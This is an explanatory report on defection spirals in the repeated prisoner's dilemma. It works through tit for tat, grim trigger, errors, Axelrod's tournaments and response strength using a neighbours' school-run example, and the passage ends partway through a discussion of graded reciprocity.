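# Defection Spirals: How Retaliation Turns One Defection into Lasting Mutual Defection

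## Repeated games, reciprocity and error

A defection spiral is a run of defections in which each party defects in response to the other. It can develop between two parties who would both rather cooperate, because each responds in kind, even to a defection made by mistake.

Two neighbours share the school run. Ruth drives both families' children on Mondays and Omar drives them on Thursdays. One Monday Ruth has a flat tyre and does not turn up, thinking Omar will understand. On Thursday Omar drives only his own children, and the next Monday Ruth drives only hers. A month later each family makes every trip itself, and each neighbour can point to the other's last move as the reason.

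Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, models arrangements of this sort as a prisoner's dilemma that the same two players face repeatedly. The game dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners who can each confess at the other's expense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

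### A single round

Both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player receives T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection or S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in the computer tournaments that made the repeated game famous.

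| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Each week of the school run is one round. If Omar drives this week, Ruth gets 3 for driving and 5 for staying at home. If Omar stays at home, she gets 0 for driving and 1 for staying at home. Ruth therefore does better by staying at home, which is defecting, whatever Omar does. The same is true for Omar, so both defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had driven.

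Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce this result. Most authors add the condition 2R > T + S, which here means 6 > 5. It ensures that two players who take turns exploiting each other, averaging 2.5 a round each, do worse than two who always cooperate.

### Repetition and the continuation probability

In theory, repeating the game does not sustain cooperation if both players know which round is the last. Suppose there are 100 rounds. Nothing follows round 100, so both defect in it. Since both foresee this, nothing they do in round 99 can change round 100, and they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start. Real players, however, behave in long games of known length much as they do in games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds.

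The argument starts from a last round, and in many relationships the parties could not name one. The standard model therefore includes a continuation probability, δ, which is the chance after each round that another follows. δ can also represent impatience, the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one, with little change to the mathematics. A payoff n rounds ahead counts for δⁿ of its face value, so a steady payoff of x per round is worth x/(1 − δ) in total. With δ = 0.9, a player can expect ten rounds, counting the present one, and steady cooperation at 3 points per round is worth 30 points. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament's rules set a 0.00346 chance of stopping after each move. This gives a δ of about 0.9965 and a median game of 200 moves.

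### Strategies

A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that determines a player's move after every possible history of play. The simplest way to compare strategies is to see how each responds to a single defection. In the table, the other player defects in the third of six rounds and cooperates in the rest.

| Strategy | Rule | Moves in rounds 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect whatever happens | D D D D D D |
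| Tit for tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other's last move | C C C D C C |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the other defects once, then defect forever | C C C D D D |
| Reactive strategy (1, 0.3) | Cooperate after a cooperation; after a defection, cooperate with probability 0.3 | C C C, then D with probability 0.7, then C C |

The strategy in the last row is a reactive strategy. A reactive strategy (p, q) cooperates with probability p after the other player cooperated and with probability q after the other defected, and ignores anything earlier. Tit for tat is (1, 0), always defect is (0, 0), and always cooperate is (1, 1). Grim trigger is not reactive because the player has to remember more than the last move.

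Reciprocity of this kind does not guarantee much cooperation. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* gives an example with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One player cooperates with probability 0.9 after the other cooperates and 0.3 after the other defects. The second player's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. In the long run, the first player cooperates in 56% of rounds and averages 1.94 points, while the second, who is less forgiving, cooperates in 44% and averages 2.57.

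Tit for tat became famous by winning both of Axelrod's tournaments. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted it, and the working part of the surviving program is a single line that copies the opponent's previous move. Knight and colleagues got the original code for all 63 entries running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat came first in about 63% of the runs. They also found that the original set of entries had suited it unusually well, and that several lesser-known entries did strongly against more varied opponents.

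### When the future deters a defection

Grim trigger is the harshest of these responses, which makes it the natural place to ask how much future a threat needs. Suppose Omar plays grim trigger and Ruth weighs up defecting now. If she keeps cooperating, she gets R in every round, worth

R/(1 − δ).

If she defects, she gets T once. From then on Omar defects, her best reply is to defect as well, and she gets P in every later round, for a total of

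T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. At δ = 0.9, Ruth expects 30 points if she keeps driving and 14 if she defects, so she keeps driving. At δ = 0.2, she expects 3.75 points from driving and 5.25 from defecting, so she defects. The threshold is 1/2 because defecting gains her 2 points now and loses her 2 points in each later round, so the threat works once she expects at least one later round on average.

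No punishment in this game is worse than permanent defection. Below the threshold, then, no milder strategy can sustain steady mutual cooperation either.

In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers on laboratory prisoner's dilemmas. Players knew the probability δ that the game would continue for another round, which was zero in some games. By their seventh game, 14% of players cooperated in the first round when δ was too low to sustain mutual cooperation, and 49% did when it was high enough. Cooperation was therefore more common when δ was high enough, but even then about half the players defected from the start.

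One reason is that players may doubt each other's strategy, whereas the derivation assumes that Ruth knows Omar is playing grim trigger. If she thinks he is equally likely to be playing grim trigger or always defecting, starting with grim trigger is worthwhile for her only if δ is at least 0.6. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that this stricter condition also left much of the variation between experiments unexplained.

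### Equilibrium, and threats a player would carry out

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by switching alone. When both players use the same strategy, it must be a best response to itself (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026, *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*). Two grim-trigger players are in Nash equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any δ, since a player who switched to cooperating would get 0 instead of 1. John Nash noted the grim-trigger equilibrium in comments on a draft of Flood and Dresher's report.

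Future rounds must count for more to sustain cooperation between two tit-for-tat players than between two grim-trigger players, because tit for tat resumes cooperation with a defector who cooperates again. Ruth can defect once, cooperate while Omar retaliates, and return to mutual cooperation in the third round. She earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so she gains nothing by defecting only if 5 ≤ 3 + 3δ, or δ ≥ 2/3.

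Nash equilibrium requires players to respond optimally only along the path that play takes, so it permits threats that a player would regret carrying out. Reinhard Selten's stronger concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires each strategy to remain a best reply after any history, including one in which a player has already defected.

Tit for tat fails this test. Suppose δ = 0.9 and Ruth has just defected. If Omar retaliates and both then keep playing tit for tat, they take turns defecting while the other cooperates. His payoffs run 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 26.3 in total. If he lets the defection pass, both go back to cooperating, which is worth 30 to him. Retaliation would be better for Omar only when δ is below 2/3, where tit for tat fails to deter Ruth in the first place.

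Grim trigger has a smaller flaw, which Northwestern University's lecture notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* show how to repair. Under the rule as stated, a player responds only to the other's defections. If Ruth defects once while Omar has always cooperated, the rule still has her cooperate in the next round, although Omar is about to defect and she would get 1 instead of 0 by defecting too. In the repaired version, both players defect forever after either of them defects. This version is subgame perfect at δ ≥ 1/2, because once both expect permanent defection, neither gains by departing from it.

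### Errors of action and errors of perception

The defections discussed so far were deliberate, but Ruth defected because of a flat tyre. This difference matters because a strategy can only respond to what a player observes, which may not include the reason for a defection.

An implementation error occurs when a player means to cooperate but defects, or the reverse. The flat tyre is an example. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) gives a lack of resources as an example cause, and models only errors that turn intended cooperation into defection. A perception error occurs when a player misreads what the other did. If Ruth had arrived on time but waited at the wrong gate, Omar would have mistaken her cooperation for defection.

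Under tit for tat, a slip and a misreading have nearly the same effect on the sequence of moves. If Ruth slips in round 3, Omar defects in round 4, Ruth in round 5 and Omar in round 6. If Omar misreads her in round 3, the first real defection is his own in round 4, and the same alternation follows. The two errors differ in what the players know afterwards. After Ruth's slip, both agree that she defected, and she may know that she did not intend it, so she can accept Omar's retaliation without answering it. After Omar's misreading, the two remember different histories. Omar believes he is retaliating, Ruth sees an unprovoked defection, and neither has any reason to apologise. Some models build in the possibility of such disagreement. In one by Jonathan Bendor, players never see each other's moves and have to infer them from their own payoffs, which vary partly by chance.

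Even rare errors greatly reduce the payoffs of strict reciprocity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move with some small fixed probability, their average payoff over a long game approaches that of two players who toss coins. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that is 2.25 a round instead of 3. An error rate of 1% leads to the same average as a rate of 10%, but more slowly. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that any implementation error removes the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation when players are limited to deterministic reactive strategies. Tit for tat is the only one of these strategies that rewards cooperation and punishes defection.

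Grim trigger does even worse. If each of two players defects by accident in 1% of rounds, the chance that both get through 50 rounds without an accident is about 37%. In the other 63% of cases, an accident has already triggered permanent defection.

### Deterrence and transmission

Because Omar sees only moves, the retaliation that deters Ruth from skipping on purpose can also start a quarrel when she misses a week because of a flat tyre. Suppose he always cooperates after a cooperation and retaliates after a defection with some fixed probability. If Ruth skips one week and then goes back to driving, she gains 2 points in the week she skips. The next week, she gets 0 instead of 3 if Omar retaliates. When the next week matters to her almost as much as the current one, skipping is worthwhile unless Omar's probability of retaliating is at least 2/3.

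That same 2/3 is the probability that Omar defects after Ruth defects by accident. If Ruth follows the same rule, she then defects in response to him with the same probability. Lowering Omar's probability of retaliating would mean fewer accidents led to further defections, but if it fell below 2/3, Ruth would gain by skipping on purpose. If he never retaliated, she could collect 5 points a week by never driving again.

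## What counts as a defection spiral

Ruth and Omar are in a defection spiral if each stays at home because the other did. They are not in one if a fuel shortage kept both cars off the road, even though they missed the same trips.

A defection is a response if the player would have cooperated had the other not defected earlier. A run of three or more defections is a spiral if every defection after the first, on either side, is a response. The first can be an accident or a choice. In the shortest spiral, Ruth defects, Omar retaliates, and Ruth retaliates in turn. If Ruth instead accepts Omar's missed Thursday and drives the next Monday, Omar has retaliated but no spiral has formed.

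Writers on conflict often define the term more narrowly. Pruitt (2007), in *Social Conflict*, describes a conflict spiral as a sequence in which each side's escalation answers the other's latest escalation, where escalation means a move to heavier tactics. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral as any conflict in which each side's hostile conduct provokes more from the other. Both definitions imply that the conflict grows. But a run of defections that never grows still harms both players, and one further defection can make it permanent, so this report counts it as a defection spiral too.

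There are three forms.

| Form | What happens | Payoff per round (5, 3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | The players take turns defecting, with one defection in each round | 5 and 0 by turns, 2.5 on average |
| Lock-in | Both defect in every round, and neither player's strategy leads out of it | 1 |
| Escalation | Each response exceeds the one before it | Falls as the responses grow |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can only cooperate or defect, so a response can exceed the last one only by lasting longer or coming more often. In most real quarrels, a response can also be more severe. Pruitt gives the example of a Kentucky coal mine between 1978 and 1980. The miners held 27 wildcat strikes, and management fired miners and took the union to court. After 115 miners spent a night in jail, the strikes continued, and bomb threats, sabotage and theft followed.

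Pruitt also observes that most escalation sequences subside fairly quickly, so a spiral need not be permanent. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) similarly use "spiral" for an extended conflict that grows out of a single misperception and "trap" for one that never ends, a kind of lock-in.

### Two tit-for-tat players after one defection

Suppose Ruth and Omar both play tit for tat and choose at the same time, and Ruth defects by accident in round 3.

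| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C |
| Omar | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |

This is the echo, and it costs each player half a point a round compared with mutual cooperation.

The defections alternate because the game consists of two separate chains of replies. In one, Ruth's move in round 3 determines Omar's in round 4, which determines Ruth's in round 5. In the other, Omar's move in round 3 determines Ruth's in round 4, which determines Omar's in round 5. Ruth's accidental defection affects only one chain, and the players keep cooperating in the other.

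A second error can end the echo. If a player who was due to defect cooperates by mistake, both players return to full cooperation. If a player who was due to cooperate defects by mistake, both chains carry defections and the pair is in lock-in. A single mistaken cooperation during lock-in brings back the echo, because it clears only one chain. When errors of both kinds are equally likely, the players in a very long game spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half in an echo and a quarter in mutual defection. Their average payoff is 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins.

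The school run, taken literally, works differently, because Ruth and Omar take turns and he knows what she did on Monday before he decides about Thursday. Their choices form a single chain, in which Ruth's choice on Monday determines Omar's on Thursday, which determines Ruth's the next Monday. One accidental defection therefore leads to defection on every later turn.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
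|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | Ruth | Omar | Ruth | Omar | Ruth | Omar | Ruth | Omar |
| Move | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D |

One flat tyre is therefore enough to leave each family making every trip itself. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) write that after one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players who take turns go on defecting until another mistake happens. They calculated average scores for a game in which helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other player 3, each move has a 5% chance of going wrong, and each player moves 100 times. Two players who always cooperate average 190 points each, while two tit-for-tat players average 104.5.

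Turn-taking is common. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) gives the examples of people asking for favours, vampire bats donating blood and ibis taking turns to lead the flock. The paper compares alternating and simultaneous moves for strategies that depend only on each player's latest move. The same strategies sustain full cooperation in both cases when players make no mistakes, but the results differ once errors occur.

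### JOSS against tit for tat

The best-known echo comes from the first of Robert Axelrod's tournaments, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). Fourteen entrants submitted programs, and each program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Every game lasted 200 moves, and two programs that always cooperated scored 600 points each.

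Johann Joss's entry, JOSS, was a variation on tit for tat. It always defected after its opponent defected, but cooperated only 90% of the time after its opponent cooperated, which makes it the reactive strategy (0.9, 0). Its extra defections were meant to earn an occasional 5 points from a cooperative opponent. Axelrod described one of its games against tit for tat.

| Moves | JOSS | Tit for tat | Points for JOSS | Points for tit for tat |
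|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | C | C | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 7 to 24 | C on odd moves, D on even | D on odd moves, C on even | 45 | 45 |
| 25 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| 26 to 200 | D | D | 175 | 175 |
| Total | | | 241 | 236 |

At move 6 JOSS made one of its random defections. Tit for tat defected in reply at move 7, JOSS did the same at move 8, and this echo continued with JOSS defecting on even moves and tit for tat on odd ones. At move 25 JOSS was due to cooperate, since tit for tat had cooperated at move 24, but it made a second random defection. That started a second echo, with JOSS defecting on odd moves and tit for tat on even ones. Both programs then defected on every move for the rest of the game, because neither ever answers a defection with cooperation.

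This game was no worse than a typical one. JOSS defects at random about once in every ten chances, so the first random defection comes around move 10 on average. During an echo it has a chance only on every second move, so the next random defection comes about 20 moves later. In the tournament scores reprinted in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015), tit for tat averaged 225 points against JOSS, and JOSS averaged 230.

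Tit for tat averaged 504 points and came first, while JOSS averaged 304 and came twelfth out of 15. Yet JOSS outscored 12 of the other 14 programs in their pairings and tied with two. (Rapoport and colleagues credit FELD, ranked just above JOSS, with 12 wins and JOSS with ten, but the match scores show the reverse.) JOSS often finished slightly ahead in games where it had badly lowered both players' scores.

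TULLOCK, based on an idea of the economist Gordon Tullock, produced echoes that grew. It cooperates for 11 moves, then cooperates ten percentage points less often than its partner did over the previous ten moves. Against tit for tat, this means it first drops to cooperating 90% of the time. Tit for tat copies its moves, so its cooperation also falls towards 90%, and TULLOCK then drops towards 80%. On average the rate falls by about ten percentage points every six or seven moves and reaches zero around move 70. This is escalation, even in a game with only two moves, because each round of replies contains more defections than the last. It ends in lock-in. TULLOCK averaged 301 points and came thirteenth.

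Axelrod concluded that a player needs to think about a defection on three levels. The first is its direct effect, which is always a gain. JOSS got 5 points at move 6 instead of 3. The second is the other player's reaction. Tit for tat defected in reply at move 7, leaving JOSS with 0 points instead of 3. The third is the player's own response to that reaction. When JOSS defected in return at move 8, it retaliated against a punishment it had provoked, and so extended it. Axelrod thought many entrants had considered the first two levels but missed the third.

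Otto Borufsen's program in the second tournament had one mechanism for escaping alternating defections and another for recovering from mutual defection. These mechanisms seem to have made little difference in the original field, where programs cooperated in 75% of moves. When Knight and colleagues reran the tournament with a 1% chance of reversing each move, average cooperation fell to 65%, the ranking changed substantially, and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat.

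### What the tournaments show about tit for tat

Amnon Rapoport and colleagues argue that tit for tat's victory depended on how Axelrod set up the contest. They took the scores from the first tournament and changed the format to a preliminary stage and a final. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, and the winner of each group went through to the final. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11.0% of the contests. The entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, second in the original ranking, won 30.0%, and the program originally ranked sixth won 24.8%.

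The two programs that overtook tit for tat did so mostly by gaining a few points at the end of each game. Both defected on the last two moves, 199 and 200, which earned them 600 points against tit for tat and left it with 595. That margin is negligible in a large field, where scores differ by hundreds of points, but it decides the winner in a final among programs that otherwise cooperate throughout. Defecting at the end works only when players know the length of the game. In the second tournament they did not, and tit for tat won again.

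Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of pairings each had won. Tit for tat came last with none, since it can never outscore its partner. The number of pairings won had no significant correlation with total points. In a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, which included random errors, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that beat more of their partners tended to score fewer points overall. But Axelrod had told his entrants to maximise total points, and counting pairings won rewards a program like JOSS for finishing slightly ahead in a spiral that leaves both players with less than half the points they could have earned.

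They are right that a ranking of strategies holds only for a particular format, scoring rule and set of opponents. They suspect that much larger payoffs for defecting on a cooperator would also have changed the winner, though they did not test this. The finding that starting an echo hurts a program's results is more robust. Leaving aside the moves at the very end, eight programs were never the first to defect. They took the top eight places in the original tournament and won 99.7% of the contests in the two-stage format.

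### Declines that resemble spirals

The parties to a conflict are often poor judges of whether they are in a spiral. Pruitt finds that in intractable conflicts, each side tends to see the other as the aggressor and itself as merely defending. Asked whether the United States and Russia were in an arms race, Ronald Reagan replied that the Russians were racing and the Americans were only trying to keep up. It is safer to look at how each side's moves depend on the other's than to rely on the parties' own accounts.

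**One-sided exploitation** looks just like lock-in after the first round. If Ruth plays tit for tat against someone who always defects, she cooperates once, and then both defect from the second round on, but only her defections are responses. If she starts cooperating again, a tit-for-tat partner cooperates in the next round, while an exploiter keeps defecting and gets 5 points each time. A grim-trigger player would also keep defecting, so the early rounds matter too, because only the exploiter defects without provocation. Conflict can also escalate on one side only, as in Pruitt's example of a chair who first suggests that a meeting return to its topic, then demands it, and finally pounds on the table.

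**A shock that hits both parties** can stop cooperation without causing a spiral. In the fuel shortage, Ruth and Omar stop driving in the same week. Each would have stopped whatever the other did, and both start again when fuel returns. In a spiral, the second party's defections come after the first's, and removing the original cause does not restore cooperation. If the trips do not resume after the shortage ends, the shock has probably set off a spiral.

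Whether that happens depends partly on what each side can see of the other's situation. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, two parties take turns acting first, neither is sure whether the other is hostile by nature, and each occasionally mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one. When both can see what the other has perceived, two peaceful parties eventually cooperate. When they can't, a single early misreading can lead to conflict in every later period if they start out mistrustful enough. The model concerns misread acts, not shared shocks, but the same reasoning would apply if Omar knew about Ruth's empty tank, because he could then excuse her absence.

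**Unravelling before a known last round.** Cooperation can also end early because both players know which round is last and reason backwards from it, as in the 100-round example. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. For several days the first defection typically came in earlier and earlier rounds, and its timing settled after about a week. About 40% of the players kept cooperating even when this lowered their payoffs. The first defection in such a game is made in anticipation of a later one, so it is not retaliation. Unravelling depends on the number of rounds left, so an experimenter can identify it by making the game longer and seeing whether the first defection comes later. Retaliation may follow the first defection and produce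 a short spiral in the final rounds.

**Players who learn separately that defection earns more.** Suppose each player repeats whatever has earned well. Ruth tries defecting, gets 5 instead of 3 and does it again. Omar separately discovers the same thing. Cooperation collapses, although neither is retaliating. The best evidence for telling these learners from retaliators is what they do after defecting on a cooperator. Someone who learns from payoffs defects again, because defection has just earned 5, while a tit-for-tat player cooperates, because the other player did. Both types defect after being exploited, so those rounds don't help tell them apart.

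In public goods games, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common fund whose proceeds everyone shares. Contributions usually start fairly high and decline, and researchers disagree about why. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* describes one explanation, that cooperative people become disappointed in the others and cut back, which is close to a spiral among several players. The other explanation, which the paper's title favours, is that self-interested people gradually learn that contributing is unprofitable.

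One way to separate the two is to run the game as a "black box", in which people make the same choices and receive the same kinds of payoff without knowing that other people are involved. They cannot be retaliating against anyone, so any decline must have another cause. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* describes an experiment of this kind by Burton-Chellew and West, in which people learned less readily from their payoffs when groups were large or when each contribution brought every member a high return. Under those conditions, players' earnings depended less clearly on their own contributions. In a comparison of 237 published games, contributions also declined more slowly under the same conditions, as learning would predict. The control is imperfect because the players still unknowingly affect one another's payoffs, so what one person learns changes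 what the others can learn from.

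## How strongly each side responds

When two parties are really responding to each other, the length of the spiral depends on how strongly they respond. A player's response strength, r, is how much her cooperation falls when the other's falls by one unit. For a reactive strategy, r can be calculated from the two probabilities.

Suppose the chance that Ruth drives this week is y. If Omar plays (p, q), his chance of driving next time is

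py + q(1 − y) = q + (p − q)y.

When y drops from 1 to 0, a player's chance of cooperating drops by p − q, so his response strength is r = p − q. Tit for tat (1, 0) has a response strength of 1, and JOSS (0.9, 0) has 0.9. A player who always repays cooperation and retaliates against two defections in three plays (1, 1/3), which gives 2/3. Players who always cooperate or always defect have a response strength of 0, since their moves don't depend on what the other player does.

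### The replies to one defection

Let both neighbours play (1, 1/3), choosing at the same time, and let Ruth have her flat tyre. Omar defects in the next round with probability 2/3. Ruth defects in the round after that only if he did, and then with probability 2/3, so her chance is 4/9. His next chance is 8/27, and so on, each reply being r times as likely as the one before. The expected number of further defections is

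r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r),

which is 2 when r = 2/3. On average, one flat tyre leads to two retaliations.

| Response strength of both players | Expected further defections | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.002% |
| 2/3 | 2 | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 90% |
| 1 | No limit | 100% |

The damage rises most steeply as r approaches 1. Quarrels end within a few rounds when a player overlooks one defection in three, but overlooking one in a hundred is little better than overlooking none. Each defection in the quarrel meets a cooperation, so the pair earns 5 points that round instead of 6. After the flat tyre, they lose 3 points in total when r = 2/3 and 10 when r = 0.9. When r = 1, they lose a point in every later round, which is the echo.

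When two players respond with different strengths, the product of those strengths decides the outcome, because the effect of a defection has to pass through both players before it returns to the one who started it. Suppose Omar plays tit for tat and Ruth forgives half his defections. If Ruth defects by mistake, Omar is certain to retaliate. Ruth then retaliates with probability 1/2, Omar with probability 1/2, Ruth with probability 1/4, and so on, for an expected total of three further defections. One player can therefore end a spiral by letting some defections pass, however strictly the other plays.

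If the product of the two response strengths is below 1, disturbances fade, but cooperation may still settle at a low level. The strategies (0.9, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.1) each have a response strength of 0.6. If x and y are their long-run rates of cooperation, then x = 0.3 + 0.6y and y = 0.1 + 0.6x, which gives the 56% and 44% quoted earlier. For JOSS against tit for tat, the equations are x = 0.9y and y = x. The product is 0.9, but the only solution is x = y = 0. Expected cooperation shrinks by a tenth every two moves and halves in about 13 moves.

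### What errors do to the loop

Suppose that each intended move is reversed with a small probability e. Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017), in *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, treat such a player as following a strategy that cooperates with probability e + (1 − 2e)p after a cooperation and e + (1 − 2e)q after a defection. The response strength falls from r to (1 − 2e)r. Tit for tat becomes (1 − e, e), with a response strength of 1 − 2e. Misreading moves at the same rate has the same effect on tit for tat.

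The long-run rate of cooperation c between two such players has to reproduce itself:

c = e + (1 − 2e)c, so 2ec = e, and c = 1/2.

The error rate cancels, so two tit-for-tat players eventually cooperate half the time, however rare their errors, and earn the 2.25 points a round quoted earlier. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit for tat's performance collapses at arbitrarily low levels of noise. In a game where a player who cooperates loses c and the other gains b, Baek and colleagues find that any errors halve each player's payoff per round, from b − c to (b − c)/2.

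Each error starts a run of defections whose expected length, counting the error itself, is 1/(1 − r). With r = 1 − 2e, that is 1/(2e). Halving the error rate e therefore doubles the length of each run, and the share of defections stays at e × 1/(2e) = 1/2. When players forgive some defections, the length of a run hardly depends on e, so rarer errors lead to fewer defections.

| Chance of error per move | Tit-for-tat pair: long-run cooperation | Tit-for-tat pair: rounds for a disturbance to halve | (1, 1/3) pair: long-run cooperation |
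|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 346 | 99.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 34 | 97% |
| 10% | 50% | 3 | 79% |

Molander concluded that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage without exposing a player to exploitation, and the last column shows how much forgiving one defection in three helps. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* similarly reports that, in whole populations, errors reduce the benefit of repetition gradually when players can respond with intermediate probabilities, but remove it at once when players use all-or-nothing reactive strategies.

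The 50% is a long-run figure, and many relationships end before it applies. At a 1% error rate, each player in a tit-for-tat pair cooperates in round n with probability 1/2 + (0.98)ⁿ/2, which is still 75% in round 34. The average is 62% over 200 rounds and 92% for players with δ = 0.9, who expect ten rounds. Molander's result therefore counts most against tit for tat in long relationships, where retaliation also deters best.

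A grim-trigger pair declines at nearly the same speed as a tit-for-tat pair, since at a 1% error rate the first accident comes after about 50 rounds on average. But the grim-trigger pair keeps declining until both players defect in almost every round and earn about 1.03 points each, while the tit-for-tat pair stops halfway.

### Cooperation by degrees

Ruth and Omar have so far had only two options, but most cooperation comes in amounts. Let each of them now decide how many days a month to drive, and let them take turns revising the number. A simple rule is to respond in a straight line to the other's latest choice:

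x′ = d + k·y,

where y is what the other just did, d is what a player would do if the other did nothing, and k is the response strength. Lindi Wahl and Martin Nowak studied rules of this kind in 1999.

Suppose Ruth and Omar both usually drive ten days a month. Ruth overreacts slightly, with k = 1.2, so she drives 1.2 fewer days for each day Omar cuts. Her d is −2, which keeps her at ten days when he drives ten. One month Omar drives only eight days. The table shows how many days each then chooses to drive, first with Omar's response strength at 0.7 and then at 0.9.

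| | Omar | Ruth | Omar | Ruth | Omar | Ruth | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.0 |

In the first row, each full exchange multiplies the shortfall by 0.84, so it halves after four exchanges and eventually disappears. By then the missing days total 27.5, of which Omar's original lapse accounts for only 2. In the second row, each exchange makes the shortfall 8% larger. On her twentieth reply Ruth stops driving altogether, and Omar's rule leaves him driving one day a month.

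In both rows, Ruth behaves the same way and Omar responds with less than he received. Cooperation recovers only if his restraint offsets her overreaction, which requires his response strength to be below 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Someone can overreact this much without malice, since people can easily judge an injury to be larger than the other party meant it to be.

*The Cycle of Violence?* (Jaeger and Paserman, 2005) applies the same product rule to two sides that take turns attacking each other. With response strengths of 1.5 and 0.75, the violence escalates, while with 0.75 and 0.4 it shrinks and stops. When the product is exactly 1, the violence continues at a constant level, as a graded version of the echo.

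The same rule also applies to increases. If Omar had driven two extra days instead of two fewer, response strengths of 1.2 and 0.9 would have pushed both neighbours up towards the most days they could drive. André and Day (2007), in *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy*, note that when the product of the response strengths exceeds 1, the players end at either the lowest or the highest possible contribution, depending on where they start. They also cover the case in which one player makes up for the other's shortfalls while the other copies, which makes the product negative. If it is below −1, the players' contributions cycle indefinitely.

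Response strengths below 1 are not enough for lasting cooperation. If d is zero and each neighbour drives nine days for every ten the other drove, the days driven fall from 10 to 9, 8.1 and 7.3, dropping below 5 on the seventh reply and below 1 on the twenty-second. This happens even though nobody skips a turn or means any harm. Two players with the same rule settle at d/(1 − k), which is zero when d is zero. If each also drives one day a month whatever the other does, they settle at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 days, ten times the unconditional contribution. JOSS and tit for tat have no such contribution, and groups whose members each give slightly less than the others drift downwards in the same way.

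### How much response is enough

A response strong enough to deter defection can be much weaker than an exact repayment. In the game where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates. Lesigang and colleagues use the fact that against any reactive strategy, one of the best replies in such a game is simply to make the same move every time. Someone who always cooperates against (p, q) earns pb − c a round, and someone who always defects earns qb. Cooperating is at least as good when

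(p − q)b ≥ c, or r ≥ c/b.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, a response strength of 1/3 is enough to deter defection in a long game. At that strength, an accidental defection causes only 0.5 further defections on average.

André and Day asked which response rules would evolve given this freedom. In their model, two players make graded donations to each other, each responding to the other's last donation, until they settle on stable amounts. Donating an amount u lowers the donor's payoff, by u² in their simulations, and raises the recipient's by 2u. Successful response rules spread through the population.

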